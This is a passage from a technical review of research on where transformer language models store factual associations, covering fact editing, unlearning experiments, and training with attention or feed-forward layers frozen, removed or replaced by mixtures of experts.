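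However, the researchers had used the same recorded outputs to choose both the heads and the vectors, so the vectors at random heads may have been weak only because the method for choosing them worked poorly there. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best available edit for each set of heads. Editing random heads this way often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both came close to training the output matrices of every attention layer. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were just as effective alone, and none of the five had stood out in the classifier test.

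The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection with truthfulness. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that a single well-chosen intervention might change, whereas editing a fact requires producing a particular answer for a particular subject. The result still applies to ROME in one respect, because ROME also optimizes the vector it inserts, and the better an edit is optimized, the less its success depends on what the chosen location did before.

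### Erasing facts from known locations

The same issue arises in unlearning, which aims to remove information from a trained model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of a model removed knowledge as effectively as updating regions selected by a localization method. But these experiments, like those of Hase and colleagues, had no independent record of where the knowledge was, so the localization methods may have picked the wrong places.

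Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (*LACUNA*, 2026) removed this uncertainty by choosing in advance where the facts would be stored. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three.

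The precision score is the probability that a method altered a randomly chosen weight from the right set more strongly than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the location scored 0.915.

SimNPO, the method that scored 0.515, still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the method that was given the location. This illustrates the override argument in a case where the location is known, since the edit changed the output without singling out the weights that had learned the facts.

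Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models briefly on other people's details and asked again for the forgotten ones. Many addresses came back after the two existing locate-then-edit methods, one of which, AlphaEdit, builds on ROME and MEMIT. Fewer came back after SimNPO, and fewest after the method given the location. Location may therefore matter more for whether a change lasts than for whether it works at first. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this retraining as well as the method given the location did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after one of the imprecise methods.

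The experiment can't show where models normally store facts, because the researchers scattered these facts at random over individual weights in both attention and feed-forward layers. This also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it can change only selected feed-forward matrices, but its precision was no better within those matrices. Researchers can also direct edits easily when they build the store themselves, as in *MLPs are Hebbians*, where they replace a whole feed-forward layer with one that holds new facts.

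For ordinary models, better localization might still make edits more reliable. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that it does if researchers first identify the components that look up the fact. Its method finds these components with classifiers or path patching and then fine-tunes only them, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Hase and colleagues tested restoration and zeroing, so their results do not rule this out.

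Whether an edit goes well also depends on more than where the fact is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same and changed only the model. With all three algorithms, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest could forget it with less damage to the knowledge they were meant to keep. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly uses evidence of location as only one input when choosing which parameters to update, and allows that choice to change during unlearning. A layer could hold a fact and still be a poor place to edit if the same weights also hold many facts that should stay.

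## What models trained with one kind of layer frozen or removed show

Freezing one kind of layer before training, or leaving it out, shows what the other layers can learn to do. This may differ from what they do when all the layers are trained together. Editing and ablation, by contrast, start from an already trained model.

Freezing a layer during training can give very different results from zeroing it afterward. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to read ten symbols and report how often each one occurs. With the feed-forward layer frozen at random values, the model still learned to get 96.6% of the counts right. When they trained both layers and then zeroed the feed-forward layer, accuracy fell to near chance. Attention can therefore learn most of this task, but it had learned only part of it in the jointly trained model. A frozen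 layer also still transforms its input using its random weights, whereas a zeroed layer contributes nothing.

### Four versions of one transformer

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained four versions of a Llama-style transformer on the same tasks. In the standard version, training changed every weight. The second version kept its feed-forward weights at their random starting values, and the third did the same with its query and key matrices. In the fourth, a fixed random matrix replaced the attention weights, so each position received the same mixture of positions whatever tokens they contained.

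One task tested retrieval from the context. The prompt listed up to 30 key-value pairs and ended with one of the keys, and the model had to give the matching value. Another task tested memorization of 262,144 pairs, each with one of 512 possible values. The pairs were random, so the model had to learn each one separately.

| Version | Retrieval | Memorization | Bits stored per parameter | Trainable parameters |
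|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 2.98 | 790,400 |
| Feed-forward layers frozen | 100% | 19% | 1.13 | 394,880 |
| Queries and keys frozen | 97.01% | 69% | 2.25 | 724,352 |
| Random, fixed attention | 11.24% | 67% | 2.18 | 724,736 |

Fixing attention nearly eliminates retrieval but leaves two-thirds of memorization, while freezing the feed-forward layers has the reverse effect. This is close to a double dissociation, although the third of memorization lost by fixing attention is considerable.

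If the test prompts vary in length as the training prompts do, the 11.24% score is close to chance, since a model that picked one of the listed values at random would score about 13%. The fixed matrix still moves information between positions, but it can't give more weight to the position whose key matches the question. So retrieval requires attention weights that depend on the tokens, as well as a way to move information between positions.

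Those weights don't require trained query and key matrices, though, because they also depend on the vectors that the matrices multiply. Training can adjust the embeddings and the other layers so that random matrices produce useful scores. In the third version, Dong and colleagues found a previous token head and an induction head that together located the right value. This version also predicted Wikipedia text fairly well, with a log perplexity (the average negative log-probability of the next token) of 3.07, compared with 2.78 for the standard model and 3.73 for the one with fixed attention.

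### How much of the memory loss comes from having fewer parameters

Freezing the feed-forward layers also halves the number of trainable parameters, so the drop from 100% to 19% is not purely an effect of the kind of layer. Dong and colleagues allow for this by dividing the amount of stored information by the number of trainable parameters. Choosing one of 512 values takes 9 bits, which gives

bits per parameter = 9 × 262,144 × accuracy / trainable parameters

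(One sentence in the paper attributes the 1.13 to the model with frozen queries and keys, but the formula gives that value for the one with frozen feed-forward layers.)

At the standard model's rate of 2.98 bits per parameter, 394,880 parameters could store half of the pairs. The model with frozen feed-forward layers learned only 19%, so having fewer trainable parameters explains much of the loss but not all of it. The standard model learned every pair, so its capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per parameter. That rate is already above the limit of 2 bits per parameter that *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found for factual knowledge, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the absolute figures.

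The 1.13 doesn't measure the capacity of attention weights, either. Freezing the queries and keys removed 66,048 trainable parameters. If the attention layers have the usual four matrices of equal size, they have about 132,000 parameters, and most of the other 263,000 must belong to the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. If those tables stored none of the pairs, attention would hold about 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 4.5 for attention and feed-forward layers together in the standard model. The tables probably store some of the pairs, which would make attention's rate lower, but the experiment can't separate their contribution from attention's.

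The two kinds of layer also appear to work together. Freezing the queries and keys removes only 8% of the trainable parameters but lowers memorization by 31 points. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the memorizing and that trained attention contributes substantially.

### Storing facts without feed-forward layers

A frozen feed-forward layer may interfere with attention by adding random vectors to the residual stream. Removing the layer avoids this. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that language models without feed-forward layers lose one specific ability, storing knowledge in their parameters. It says that models tend to store knowledge in feed-forward layers, but not only there, because attention weights also store associations.

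Nichani and colleagues proved that either kind of layer can hold the facts in a one-block transformer. In both arrangements they describe, attention heads first pick out the subject and the relation, such as "France" and "capital".

- If attention stores the facts, the value and output matrices turn each of these tokens into the sum of the vectors of all its possible answers. "France" supports every answer about France, "capital" supports every capital, and only "Paris" gets support from both. Chughtai and colleagues found heads in Pythia 2.8B whose outputs overlap on the right answer in much the same way.
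- If the feed-forward layer stores them, the value and output matrices copy the two tokens unchanged. The feed-forward layer then receives the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital" and maps it to "Paris".

When Nichani and colleagues trained such models on 1,024 facts, accuracy stayed near 100% as they moved parameters from one kind of layer to the other, provided that attention kept enough parameters to find the relevant tokens. Across many model shapes, the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. Total size therefore matters more for this task than how the parameters are divided. But every subject in the task is a single token, so the model never has to combine the tokens of a name like "Space Needle" before looking it up.

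Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on facts having a subject and a relation. One attention layer with H heads of size d_h, and vectors of length d, can memorize the next token for at least

H × d_h + d

arbitrary sequences. For each sequence, the heads' outputs and the vector already in the stream together provide this many numbers. With suitable queries and keys, the resulting lists of numbers are linearly independent, so one linear map can send each of them to whatever answer is required. With 20 heads of size 10 and vectors of length 10, the guarantee covers 210 sequences. The number that trained models memorized grew much faster with the number of heads than this bound does.

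Dana and colleagues also compared an attention-only model with a model that had the same number of parameters but used a single attention head and a feed-forward layer. The attention-only model memorized more. They attribute this to training, because the feed-forward layer was still far from its full potential when attention had finished learning. They conclude that feed-forward layers memorize better apart from such optimization problems, but their experiment doesn't show this.

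This ranking is the opposite of the one in Dong and colleagues' table, but the two experiments measure different things. Dong and colleagues halved the number of trainable parameters without adding any to attention to compensate, whereas Dana and colleagues kept the total equal. Their task was also far smaller, with only 2,500 possible pairs of tokens.

### Why training puts simple associations in feed-forward layers

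If either kind of layer can store an association, something about training must determine which one does. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that feed-forward layers learn simple associations first because they receive a clearer training signal.

A distributional association here is a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "to". In-context reasoning combines several tokens, which may be far apart. The test task requires both. Each text has a trigger token and its own correct answer. The answer follows the trigger half of the time, and a noise token that is the same in every text follows it the other half. The text ends with the trigger, and the model predicts the next token.

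A two-layer transformer trained on this task gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed its second feed-forward layer, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98. The feed-forward layer had stored the link between the trigger and the noise token, while attention in the second layer attended only to positions where the correct answer followed the trigger.

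To explain this division, they analyze the first training step of a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, whose trainable weights all start at zero. The margin below is the noise token's score minus the highest score of any other token, η is the learning rate, α is the share of noise and N is the number of ordinary tokens:

margin from the feed-forward layer ≈ η × α

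margin from attention ≈ η × α / N

The trigger is the last token, so the feed-forward layer receives it directly, and every example that ends in noise strengthens the link between the trigger and noise. Attention starts with equal weights on all positions, so it passes on an average of the whole text, and each token contributes only a small share. With 65 ordinary tokens and α at 0.5, the margin is 0.5η for the feed-forward layer and about 0.008η for attention.

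A higher learning rate for attention would amplify its signal, but also the random variation between examples. Attention can learn the link reliably only when the number of examples is at least roughly proportional to N, whereas the feed-forward layer needs far fewer. Chen and colleagues prove, for the same simplified model with unlimited data, that once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise, the training signal favours attending to the correct answers over the noise.

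The argument explains why feed-forward layers get a head start, but not why attention could never store the link. In a model without feed-forward layers, the association settles in attention's value matrix instead. There it occupies a separate and weaker component of the matrix, and removing that component leaves mostly correct predictions. (The proof covers a case with two possible answers.)

It is less clear whether the argument extends to factual recall. Chen and colleagues classify factual recall as in-context reasoning, because the model has to combine a subject with a relation. But they note that their definition could cover predictions from the last token's whole residual stream, which may contain information about earlier tokens. Once early attention has assembled "Space Needle" at the position of "le", the vector there could serve as the trigger. Feed-forward layers would then have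 the same advantage in learning "Seattle", although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Trimming a feed-forward matrix

To look for the same division in ordinary language models, Chen and colleagues used LASER, a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ are in descending order and measure the strength of each part. LASER keeps the strongest parts and deletes the rest, often more than 80% of the total. Applying it to a feed-forward matrix in Pythia-1B changed the model's predictions for the word after "Madrid is located in" as follows.

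| Next word | Full model | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| "southern" | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| "northern" | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The deleted parts of the matrix evidently promoted common words such as "the", and the model could still recall Madrid's country without them. This doesn't show where the model stores the country, because the strongest parts of the matrix and all the other feed-forward layers were still there. Answering "the" wasn't a mistake, since the full model goes on to write "the north of Spain". The full model also answers "Spain" when the prompt ends with "in the country of".

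Saved versions of Pythia-1B from different stages of training support the claim about order. Both on the earlier prompts and on prompts where the right answer was a name already mentioned, the model began to give "the" a high probability after about 10 training steps. It learned to prefer the right name only after about 2,000 steps. Trimming also helped with the name prompts. At 14,000 steps, it raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3, averaged over 100 sentences.

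The benefit was inconsistent on harder problems. With one worked example in the prompt, trimming raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the usual eight examples, it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 53.8%. The deleted parts may have interfered with reasoning when the prompt had one example, but they were useful when it had eight.

### Training attention to use a ready-made store

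Dugan and colleagues put feed-forward layers that already stored facts into one-layer transformers. They had to hold attention's value and output matrices fixed to keep attention from storing facts too, and they removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the feed-forward layer. Their need for these restrictions suggests that ordinary training wouldn't have confined the facts to the feed-forward layer.

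A layer may also contain facts that the rest of the model can't use. *MLPs are Hebbians* explains this with the decoding margin, the score of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. If the layer receives exactly the right key, any positive margin is enough. But attention usually mixes in something from the other tokens, and this can reverse a small margin. For one construction with evenly spread random embeddings, the smallest margin over all the facts is at least

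1 − C × √(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the input vector and C is a constant. Adding facts shrinks this guaranteed margin, so a layer can become unreliable inside a transformer before it runs out of storage. In an experiment with trained layers, accuracy on the recall task likewise lagged until the margin was well above zero.

The researchers then trained a one-layer transformer to name who wrote a given book, with the facts stored in a frozen feed-forward layer. They replaced that layer with one containing a revised set of facts and changed nothing else. With 10% of the facts revised, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines success on edited prompts, success on reworded prompts and preservation of other facts. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing editing methods they tried, scored 0.550. The swap raised perplexity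 on the rest of the text by only 2%.

In this case, the place where an edit succeeds is also where the facts are stored, because the researchers put them there and trained the model to use them. The result shows that attention and feed-forward layers can divide the work this clearly, but not that they do so in a language model whose training lets both store facts.

Attention needs very little training to use facts stored in a feed-forward layer. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model must infer from its stored facts that the question is about nationality, and then look up Curie's. When the facts were in a fixed feed-forward layer, training attention on eight sequences was often enough for high accuracy. In theory, the number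 of sequences needed grows only polylogarithmically with the number of stored facts.

By contrast, the model can't learn an arbitrary fact from examples of other facts. This difference helps explain the division of labor, because one attention pattern can serve every fact, while each fact needs its own entry in the store. However, training also included the name of the relation as an intermediate step. Huang and colleagues prove that without this step, the simplified model can't get more than a third of the answers right.

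### When a new feed-forward design moves work into attention

The division of labor also depends on how the feed-forward layer is built. Smithline and Mascioli compared an ordinary layer with a mixture of experts, which splits the layer into smaller networks and sends each token to only one of them. Their mixture had four experts and about as many parameters in total as the ordinary layer. Every version learned to add 7 to a three-digit number perfectly, working digit by digit.

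| Feed-forward design | Accuracy with attention zeroed | Accuracy with feed-forward layer zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| One full-width layer | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| One layer with a quarter of the width | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Four experts, learned routing | 16.8% | 44.3% |
| Four experts, fixed random routing | 15.8% | 49.1% |

With the mixture of experts, attention alone got 44.3% of the digits right, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary design. Judging by the narrow layer, about 12 points of this difference come from giving each token fewer neurons, and the other 21 or so come from dividing the tokens among experts. Assigning tokens to experts at random had about the same effect as learned routing. When each token could use two experts instead of one, attention alone got 18.7% right.

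Attention took over this work even though the experts could also learn it. When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at random values and trained the rest, every design still solved the task. Every design also solved it when they froze the feed-forward layer instead. Either kind of layer can therefore learn the addition, and the design of the feed-forward layer affects how much of it each one learns when they train together.

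The shift was much smaller for addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113. Zeroing the feed-forward layer left 7.5% accuracy with experts and 1.3% with the ordinary design. With a frozen feed-forward layer, the ordinary design reached only 3.9% and the mixture of experts 1.6%, so attention has little ability to replace the feed-forward layer in this task. In the counting task, attention could learn to cope with a frozen feed-forward layer, but using experts hardly changed the result of zeroing it, which suggests that attention doesn't always take over a task it can learn.

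None of these tasks involves recalling facts, and the models have only one layer. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the feed-forward layers use all their neurons to process every token. If the same shift occurs for facts in large language models, evidence from those two models may overstate the role of feed-forward layers in mixture-of-experts models.
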